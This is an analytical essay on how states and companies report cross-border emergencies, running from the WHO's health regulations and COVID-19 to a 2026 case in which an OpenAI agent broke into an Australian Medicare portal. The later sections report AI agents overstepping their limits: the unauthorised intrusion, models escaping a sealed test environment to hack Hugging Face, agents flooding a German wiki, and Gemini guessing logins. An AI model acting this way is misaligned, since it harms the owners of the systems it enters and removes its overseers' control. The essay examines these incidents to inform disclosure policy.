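2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

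If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. Otherwise it can wait, but it must reassess the event when it learns more.

The first public report of COVID-19 shows how the chart works. On 31 December 2019, the health commission of Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. It said it had found no clear evidence that the disease passed between people and no infected medical staff. An official with only those facts could still have answered the chart's questions, because the annex gives examples for each.

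There were few cases, but the annex lists an outbreak in a densely populated area as a sign of high impact, so the answer to the first question is probably yes. The answer to the second is certainly yes, because the annex gives an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event. Those two answers are enough to require notice. A yes to the third is doubtful if the disease does not pass between people. The answer to the fourth is yes, because one of the annex's tests is whether similar events have led to restrictions before, and SARS had. China therefore had to notify the WHO even on the most reassuring account of the outbreak.

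Under the fourth question, the duty to report grows stronger as other governments become more likely to close their borders, even though closed borders are what a government with an outbreak has most reason to fear. The annex also counts questions from foreign officials or journalists towards a yes, so a rumour abroad can help trigger the duty.

### Twenty-four hours from when?

Article 6 gives the state 24 hours to notify the WHO, which is much more precise than "forthwith" in the Early Notification Convention. But the 24 hours start only once the state has assessed the event, and the article does not limit how long the assessment can take. Annex 1 requires each state to be capable of assessing urgent reports within 48 hours, but this is a standard for the state's health system and not clearly a deadline in any particular case.

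Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all proposed putting a 48-hour limit on assessment in Article 6 itself, according to a compilation of proposed amendments by WHO (2023). The final text has no such limit, so a government can delay its notice by assessing slowly without plainly breaking the article.

Two other articles make it harder for states to delay. Under Article 7, a state must give the WHO all relevant information if it has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may become an international emergency. This applies whatever the event's origin, so it covers a laboratory leak or a deliberate attack. Under Article 8, a state that knows too little to complete the chart should still keep the WHO informed and consult it. After notifying the WHO, a state must keep supplying details such as laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths.

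### What the WHO can do with a rumour

Article 9 lets the WHO use reports that do not come from the government concerned, such as news stories or messages from doctors. Other states that find evidence of a risk outside their territory, in the form of infected travellers, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods, must tell the WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. By contrast, Sweden could choose in 1986 whether to share what its air filters had caught.

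When an unofficial report suggests a possible international emergency, Article 10 requires the WHO to ask the state to verify it. The state has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information is available. The Regulations define "verification" as the state's own confirmation of what is happening, rather than an inspection. The WHO can offer to help with an on-site assessment, but it cannot send a team uninvited. If the state declines the offer and the danger is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other governments.

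Article 11 of the Regulations generally stops the WHO from sharing a state's notice with other governments until certain conditions are met, such as a declared emergency, confirmed international spread, or evidence that the state cannot contain the disease. The IAEA, by contrast, must pass on a nuclear notification immediately. A government might report a suspected outbreak sooner if its trading partners will not hear of it the same day, but those partners then have less time to prepare.

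The WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general must consult the state of origin, but if they still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general consults a committee of experts and then makes the final decision. In May 2026 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus used this power for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, according to his speech in HIFA's *World Health Assembly, 18–23 May 2026 (5) WHO Director-General's address* (2026). Nobody has a comparable power under the Early Notification Convention.

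### COVID-19: the first month

The WHO learned of the Wuhan cluster through its own monitoring rather than from a formal notice. Its office in China found the health commission's announcement online, and its monitoring system picked up a report from ProMED, a service that circulates news of outbreaks. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information. They replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline had passed.

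The most important information came later. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before its genome became public on 11 January, and China did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led an independent review requested by the WHO's members. Their panel reported in May 2021 that doctors in Wuhan had spotted the unusual cases quickly, but that the procedures for notifying and verifying them were too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020. It also blamed the governments that received the warning, most of which waited through February to see what would happen. An earlier notice from China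 would have given those governments more time, but there is little sign they would have used it.

The panel recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about an outbreak without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Both powers would have reduced the WHO's dependence on what China chose to release.

American officials have blamed the WHO more directly. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reports that Jim O'Neill, the US deputy health secretary, accused it of ignoring a warning from Taiwan in late 2019. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, did email the organisation on 31 December to ask for more information. The email mentioned that patients were in isolation but did not say that the disease was spreading between people. O'Neill's charge is therefore too strong, although a careful reader might have taken the isolation as a hint that it was spreading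 this way.

### Omicron: a prompt notice and closed borders

South Africa acted much as the drafters of the Regulations had wanted when its scientists identified a heavily mutated variant of the coronavirus in November 2021. It reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The United States, the European Union and many other governments soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's government protested that it was being punished for detecting new variants quickly.

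The variant, which the WHO named Omicron, had already spread. Dutch scientists found it in a sample taken on 19 November, five days before South Africa's report. The travel bans may have slowed its arrival in some places, but they could not keep it out of countries where it was already circulating.

Article 43 is meant to restrain such measures. A government may go further than the WHO advises, but it must rely on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict travel more than reasonable alternatives would. If it refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must generally explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot order it to stop. The government must also review the measure within three months, but this requirement did little to help South Africa because the American ban ended after about one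 month.

The governments that closed their borders also had an argument, because on 25 November nobody knew how severe Omicron was or how well vaccines worked against it. Article 43 allows a state to act on incomplete information. Stopping flights was the quickest precaution, but it did the most damage to the country that had sent the warning.

### The 2025 amendments and the American exit

The World Health Assembly adopted amendments on 1 June 2024, and they took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025. They make only modest changes to notification. The chart now specifically lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, such as the one in Wuhan in December 2019. The amendments also change "may" to "should" in two provisions, one on a state consulting the WHO when it lacks the information to complete the chart, and the other on the WHO sharing information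 about a serious risk when a government refuses its help.

The amendments also create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that threatens to overwhelm health systems in many countries. A new committee of all the parties will help them carry out the Regulations, but it can't punish anyone. The WHO did not get either power the independent panel had recommended. It must still consult a government before acting on an unofficial report, and it still needs an invitation to investigate on site. NUS Centre for International Law (2024), at the National University of Singapore, saw potential for gradual improvement in countries' health capacities but thought it was too early to know whether this would happen.

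Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time, whereas states must ratify amendments to the Espoo Convention before they take effect. The opt-out rule makes the Regulations easier to update, but a government can still refuse. The United States rejected a new set of amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the main deadline, as HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) announced. Four states that had rejected an earlier set had until March 2026 to decide on the new one.

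The United States then left the WHO in January 2026. A country outside the organisation can still take part in the warning system by formally accepting the Regulations, but the WHO lost its largest donor. According to 林, it cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and internal documents showed that 2,371 of its 9,401 staff had left within about half a year. China is now the largest payer of compulsory dues, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. The cuts could weaken notification because WHO staff sift the unofficial reports and press governments for answers.

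### The cost of an honest report

The response to Omicron is the best evidence for the criticism that countries are punished for reporting honestly under the Regulations. After South Africa gave notice, other governments closed their borders just before its summer tourist season, and none owed it compensation. Another country with a worrying laboratory result might reasonably decide to wait for a few more samples, and it could use the open-ended assessment period in Article 6 as an excuse.

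Defenders of the Regulations can reply that unofficial reports make it much harder for governments to stay silent. China reported SARS to the WHO nearly three months after the first cases, but when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, doctors' messages and leaked documents were circulating online within days of the first laboratory results. Scientists in Botswana and Hong Kong had also found Omicron, so if South Africa had kept quiet, the news would probably have come out soon anyway. South Africa would then have faced the same travel bans and a reputation for concealment. Articles 9 and 10 add to this pressure by letting the WHO take a foreign laboratory's finding to the government concerned and demand an answer within a day.

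This reply is convincing about the existence of an outbreak but much less so about the details. In early January 2020, anyone could read about the pneumonia in Wuhan, but other governments lacked the genome and a clear account of how the disease spread. Chinese laboratories and hospitals had that information. A government under pressure from rumours can admit what everyone already knows and withhold the rest.

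A government can also avoid having to report an outbreak by not looking for one. South Africa could report Omicron early because it had invested in genetic sequencing. A country with weaker laboratories would have had nothing to report, and other countries would not have suspended its flights. The Regulations require every state to maintain the capacity to detect outbreaks, but there is no penalty for states that don't.

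Governments are negotiating a system that could reward openness by combining rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences with fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for completing it. Access to vaccines would give a country like South Africa a clearer reason to share what it finds, though it would not make up for lost tourism.

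## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system, June 2026

AI is not covered by any treaty like those on nuclear accidents and epidemics, so when a foreign AI model enters a government's systems, that government depends on someone choosing to tell it. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. An AI agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by browsing websites and running programs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an agent hacking a government website. Australia learned of the break-in 83 days later, from an email OpenAI sent to an inbox for public tip-offs.

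The agent did little damage. But the Australian government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, which make it possible to trace most of the delay.

### What the agent did

While testing its models, OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on the released documents, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with overall figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance, run by the agency Services Australia. The agent found a weakness in the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

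News reports give different dates for the intrusion. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives 18 July. A later Associated Press story, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), gives 18 June. The July date is evidently a mistake, because the documents put the intrusion between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time, which was late morning on 18 June in California.

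According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, other personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal information, and that other government services were unaffected. Richard Marles, the defence minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive", and it has since become public.

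At first, Albanese and OpenAI seemed to disagree about whether the agent had changed anything on the server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted on the day the news broke that Albanese accused the agent of writing files to an internal server, while OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate statistics and file names. The email largely settles the question in Albanese's favour, because OpenAI had already told Services Australia about the test file.

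They also described the event differently. Albanese called it a hack by a rogue agent, while OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed websites in ways "they were not authorised to". Both accepted that nobody had told the agent to break in. They mainly disagreed about how long the company had taken to report the incident, and OpenAI soon conceded that point too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company admitted at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had botched its handling of the incident.

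Other Australian sites were involved besides the Medicare portal. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported breaches of at least four government websites. The premier of New South Wales said that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau. By the October hearing, OpenAI had told the government about a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed its models' transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

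### Where the time went

The public learned of the intrusion on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. The delay had several causes, and OpenAI was not responsible for all of them.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Deciding to tell Australia | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
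| Reaching someone who would read the message | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Passing it up to the Prime Minister's office | 11 to 19 September | About 8 days |
| Telling the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

OpenAI found the intrusion only when it reviewed records of what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day. Australia's security agencies had noticed nothing, and Albanese asked the government's inquiry to find out why. Unlike after Chernobyl, independent detection failed, even though the evidence was on a server that the Australian government controlled. Even after the warning, officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

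The next four weeks are harder to excuse. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not write to Australia until 10 September. It may have needed some of that time to check what the agent had reached, but it could have sent a short first message and followed up with the details, the approach the Early Notification Convention takes to the same problem.

Outside pressure may have helped prompt OpenAI to contact Services Australia. On 4 September, researchers published a report about another group of OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed that incident, and within a week it emailed Services Australia. The timing could be a coincidence, since OpenAI was already reviewing its agents.

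OpenAI sent the message at 2:42 a.m. to an address where members of the public report security problems. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said in Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'* (2026) that somebody checks this inbox once a day and that many of the messages are hoaxes. Nobody noticed the email on the day it arrived, and staff found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September.

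With its large legal staff, OpenAI could have found a better address for its message. Australia had a National Cyber Security Coordinator and an AI Safety Institute, and either would probably have understood the message at once. But it is unclear whether the government had told foreign AI companies which office to contact. A point of contact like those the nuclear convention requires would have helped. The lack of one caused a delay of only a day and a half, but an agent that was still active could do a great deal in that time.

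Services Australia staff began sorting through the details of the message on Friday and started testing the claimed weakness on Monday. That day, the agency's chief information security officer gave its other technology executives an early warning about "a potential vulnerability". Staff confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

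The way OpenAI wrote the email may have contributed to this. It called the problem a "security vulnerability", and large agencies receive reports of those all the time. This case was unusual because a company's AI had already used the vulnerability without permission. A standard form for AI incidents, like the nuclear convention's list of required data, could have put that fact at the top. Services Australia also had known weaknesses. Information Age had earlier reported on an audit that found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective".

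In the last few days before the breach became public, the government was worried that OpenAI might announce it before ministers were ready. Ministers had some reason to wait for the technical briefing, but the public did not learn of the breach until two days after that briefing.

### What an earlier warning would have changed

An earlier warning would have let Services Australia fix the portal sooner. The weakness stayed open for at least 83 days after the agent used it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Once officials understood the problem, they closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. Warnings are valuable because they allow protective steps like these. Poland took such a step in 1986 when it handed out iodide, although much more was at stake then.

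If a rule had required OpenAI to tell Australia within 72 hours of documenting the incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The rule would not have shortened the previous 54 days, because OpenAI could not report an intrusion it had not noticed. To shorten that period, a law would also have to make developers monitor their agents during tests.

The low stakes also make it risky to generalise from these delays. Albanese described the direct implications as minor. If the agent had copied patients' records, OpenAI might have telephoned a minister the same day, and the inbox staff might have raised the alarm on the Friday afternoon. But the people involved had to decide how urgent the incident was before they knew how much harm the agent had done, and Services Australia could not assess the harm without OpenAI's records.

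### No government had to warn Australia

The United States was the state of origin because OpenAI is an American company under its jurisdiction. There appears to be no public information on whether the US government knew about the intrusion before Australia did, or told the Australian government anything. Satter, a Reuters journalist, quotes OpenAI's statement in early September that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on reporting such behaviour. The statement does not establish that OpenAI had told any of them about the Medicare portal.

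On 23 September, New York time, Prime Minister Albanese raised Australia's complaint by telephone with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Both were in New York for meetings at the United Nations, where Altman addressed a special session of the Security Council that day on the dangers of AI. Under the nuclear and health treaties, one government reports to others through an international organisation, but in this case a company held the important facts and dealt directly with the affected state.

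International law probably did not require the United States to act. *Corfu Channel* concerns dangers that a state knows about, and nobody has established that the US government knew about this one. The International Law Commission's articles on prevention cover only "significant" harm with "physical consequences". Even if a court accepted that software could have physical consequences, the loss of some aggregate health statistics would hardly count as significant harm.

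OpenAI does not seem to have had a legal duty to tell Australia either. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying was at their own discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). They said they would welcome a law that required it. Australia already required firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but policy experts who spoke to Reuters treated a duty on AI companies to report breaches by their own products as something still to be added. California and the European Union require some incident reports, but these go to their own authorities.

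OpenAI also had internal rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which has a section on reporting "critical safety incidents" to outsiders. The people applying it may not have considered a break-in critical if it exposed no personal data. A company that decides for itself which incidents it must report can leave out those that a foreign government would want to know about.

### Intrusions elsewhere, and who found them

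The Australian incident was one of several in 2026. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, where developers store and share AI models and code. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the models reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face announced the breach about a week before the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, which it did not name, during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Google said its Gemini model had broken into several systems by guessing login details.

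The clearest case outside Australia and the United States is the German wiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents there. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff.

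Independent detection is therefore possible for AI, at least sometimes. Hugging Face noticed intruders in systems that its own engineers watched closely, and the wiki kept a public record that outsiders could search. The Medicare portal had neither close monitoring nor a public record. Agents are likely to get better at using systems without leaving obvious traces, so a government would be unwise to rely on finding every intrusion itself.

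### OpenAI's disclosure framework

The wiki episode led OpenAI to promise a public framework for reporting "misaligned" behaviour, which conflicts with what a model's developers intended. It said at the time that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training, testing or use. In mid-September it introduced the framework, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses cases such as models acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models, or evading oversight.

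This definition is broad enough to cover the Medicare intrusion because it depends on what the model did, not on how much harm followed. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides when a case meets the definition. The Early Notification Convention shares the second weakness, since each state decides whether its own accident qualifies, but states accept the convention as law.

In its apology on 28 September, OpenAI promised to fund better cyber defences in Australia and to set up a local response task force. It also offered to help develop ways for companies and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company told the October hearing it had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

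### Australia's planned law

The government ordered a rapid review by its own departments and agencies, including the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, whose own slow handling of an email was one of the issues in the incident. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has not published the findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The Cyber Security Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) provides for a Cyber Incident Review Board, which could in principle have carried out a more independent review.

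The recommendations are more cautious than the headlines about them. The third, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation sets no rule or starting date. Prime Minister Albanese went further when announcing the response, saying that companies would have to notify the government rapidly and that a new AI safety regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

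The regulator would also enforce rules on security controls, the management of serious risks, published safety frameworks and independent testing. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would run the tests. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

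A law that requires reports of misaligned behaviour would cover an event like the Medicare intrusion, which a trigger based on serious harm would miss. But models behave in unintended ways very often, mostly without affecting anyone outside the company, so a regulator could receive more reports than it can read. A narrower trigger, such as unauthorised entry into someone else's computer system, would be easier to check and would still have covered this case.

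Two of the recommendations are also in tension. The fourth would encourage companies to report incidents and near misses by limiting how the information they disclose can be used, much as existing rules limit how agencies may use information about cyber incidents. Under the eighth, officials would consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued that executives should face criminal liability because these companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

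The argument for protecting companies that report incidents is that Australia knew about the intrusion only because OpenAI reported it. The company then faced a public rebuke and calls for its prosecution, much as South Africa faced travel bans after it reported Omicron. Another developer might respond by checking its old records less carefully. The argument for penalties is that OpenAI waited a month to report even though it faced no legal punishment for the intrusion or the delay. A sensible compromise would protect companies that report quickly and punish those that conceal what they know. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare portal.

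The planned law would require the company to warn the affected state directly, rather than create a duty between states. This is faster than passing the warning through the US government and does not depend on American goodwill. It has a good chance of working with OpenAI because the company has a partner for a large data centre in Sydney and wants to sell its products in Australia. The Australian government says the rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country.

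A developer with no business in Australia could ignore the rules, even though its agents could reach Australian websites as easily as those of a developer that does business there. Smaller countries also have less to offer a company in return for complying. If each of them passed its own law, a developer whose agents had entered systems in 30 countries might face 30 deadlines and 30 definitions of an incident. The United States might also resist. Australia's rules on social media and payments for news had already angered the Trump administration before the breach, and technology policy experts told Reuters that new AI rules could add to the strain.

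## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

OpenAI voluntarily told Australia about the Medicare intrusion. In September 2026 the United States and China, which have the leading frontier developers, promised to set up a direct line between their governments for reporting AI incidents. As of 21 November, the latest date with public information, neither government had announced that the line was open or accepted a duty to use it.

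### From a proposal to an announcement

The two governments had been discussing AI risks since President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh of the think tank IAPS, notes that China's foreign ministry then announced a government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

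Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented it as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen them for discussion. A Chinese negotiator confirmed that AI had come up, but the official Chinese account did not mention the American proposal.

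President Xi Jinping was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the leaders had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published its list of results from the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included the channel for AI incidents. The Chinese government published a matching list the next day.

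Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* on 3 October that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Bessent may have given the interview before the announcement, or the leaders may have agreed on the idea and left the procedure for later.

A speech on 10 November supports the second explanation, because six weeks after the summit the two sides still only expected to create the channel. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also expected the two sides to establish a direct channel so that either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving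 its models.

### The two governments' wording

The governments published separate statements, and no signed text is public. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The two governments promised the channel in almost identical sentences, but the White House wrote "SI incidents" where China wrote "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

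*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the new term "superintelligence". The Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), uses "AI" throughout. The governments evidently mean the same technology, so the difference is harmless in a press release. But "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. If the definition of a reportable incident used that term, a government that didn't want to report an incident could argue that its model didn't qualify.

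The two governments also gave slightly different dates. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have fit only the American wording. Both called it the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the September talks as the first.

Chinese and American officials also emphasised different dangers. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi speaks of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Bessent told Axios that the September talks had covered both misuse by non-state actors and AI agents that nobody controls. The difference could matter because a government that reports an uncontrolled agent may have to admit that one of its own companies has failed, whereas misuse is usually somebody else's crime.

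### No sign that the channel is open

As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for closer communication on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. It doesn't mention the channel or a session of the dialogue.

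On 20 November Bessent named an agreement on military AI as one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his summary that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". The report does not mention the incident channel. Bessent would have had good reason to announce the channel if it had opened that week, so it probably had not. The report is weaker evidence about whether the dialogue had taken place, because officials could have met quietly or later in the month. The leaders' next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

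The United States and China have not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, what an alert would contain or what the recipient should do next. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out within hours of the announcement that the governments had given no threshold for an incident, and they still had not given one by mid-November. The only public hints about the threshold come from the American side. The September proposal concerned incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and Bessent's November speech referred to "serious" ones.

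### A channel is not a duty

A channel is a way to send a message, with an office at each end, a secure connection and perhaps a standard form, while a duty determines when a government has to send one. The Early Notification Convention has both: Article 7 creates the points of contact, and Article 2 obliges the state of origin to use them. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had a duty to warn but no dedicated line for sending the warning.

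The United States and China have promised to set up a channel, but not to report incidents through it. If an American model got into Chinese computer systems, the United States could say nothing without breaking its September commitment. Even if a court treated the two announcements as a binding agreement, it could order the governments only to set up the channel. Any duty to warn would have to come from general international law, and how that law applies to software is uncertain.

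A channel still has some value without a duty, since an agreed office that is always staffed would have helped both Sweden in 1986 and Australia in 2026. But the Soviet officials who denied the Chernobyl accident could already reach other states by telephone, and a better channel would not have given them a reason to tell the truth.

The American government seems unlikely to make using the channel a duty soon. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

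### Designs proposed before the summit

Karson and Koh published their proposal between the May and September summits, and Bessent's plan resembles it in several ways. They recommend a bilateral channel because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. The channel would be voluntary and carry only technical information about incidents. Civilian agencies would run it because political disputes are more likely to interrupt military contacts than civilian ones.

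For the American end, they suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with frontier developers. The State Department already runs a centre for exchanging nuclear notifications with Russia. For the Chinese end, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. Pairing diplomats with engineers is sensible because the diplomats might not understand an alert on their own, and the engineers might not be able to get it to a minister.

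They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The Medicare intrusion and most of the other break-ins of 2026 would almost certainly have fallen below this high threshold.

An undated two-country plan, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, has a much lower threshold with numbers in it. A government would report an incident within 48 hours if an AI system caused any of the following:

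- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses above $200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour

The report would name the failure, state whether it was contained, and include a model card, a short document on what the model can do and how its developer tested it. Officials could check these triggers without agreeing on what "serious" means. But the $200,000 threshold is very low. One faulty AI tool at a mid-sized company could cost that much in an afternoon, and neither government would want to explain every such case to its main rival. Reporting would also be voluntary, so no one would have to report an incident even if it met a trigger.

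Karson and Koh's most useful recommendation is to use the line regularly for non-emergency exchanges. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point in their title. The IAEA's exercises and minor reports have kept the channel for nuclear accidents in regular use. Between rivals, routine messages would also give each side some idea of how reliable the other's messages are.

### When an accident looks like an attack

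The channel would be most valuable for stopping one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that such a mistake could still happen because the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

Suppose an American company's AI agent leaves a test environment and enters the control system of a Chinese port. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in the United States. They can see what the intruder did, but not whether an intelligence agency ordered it. The US government then calls to say it was an accident, which is also what it would say if the intrusion were an attack.

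The call would therefore be more convincing if it included details the Chinese engineers could check and use, such as the addresses the agent operated from, the times it was active, and a way to lock it out. An attacker would be reluctant to reveal these. The company would also have to discover the intrusion before the Chinese did, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the one in Australia.

Karson and Koh would use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state. That is reasonable once the facts are known, but in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident is hostile or who is responsible. The line would have to be open to messages about unexplained events, and the recipient would have to accept that some might later prove to be hostile.

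Distrust makes every such message riskier to send. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold it back. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent has described some Chinese models as "dangerous" and said people use them in cyberattacks. A Chinese official might expect the US to use an honest report about a runaway model to justify more restrictions, while an American official might worry that a detailed report would show China what an unreleased model can do.

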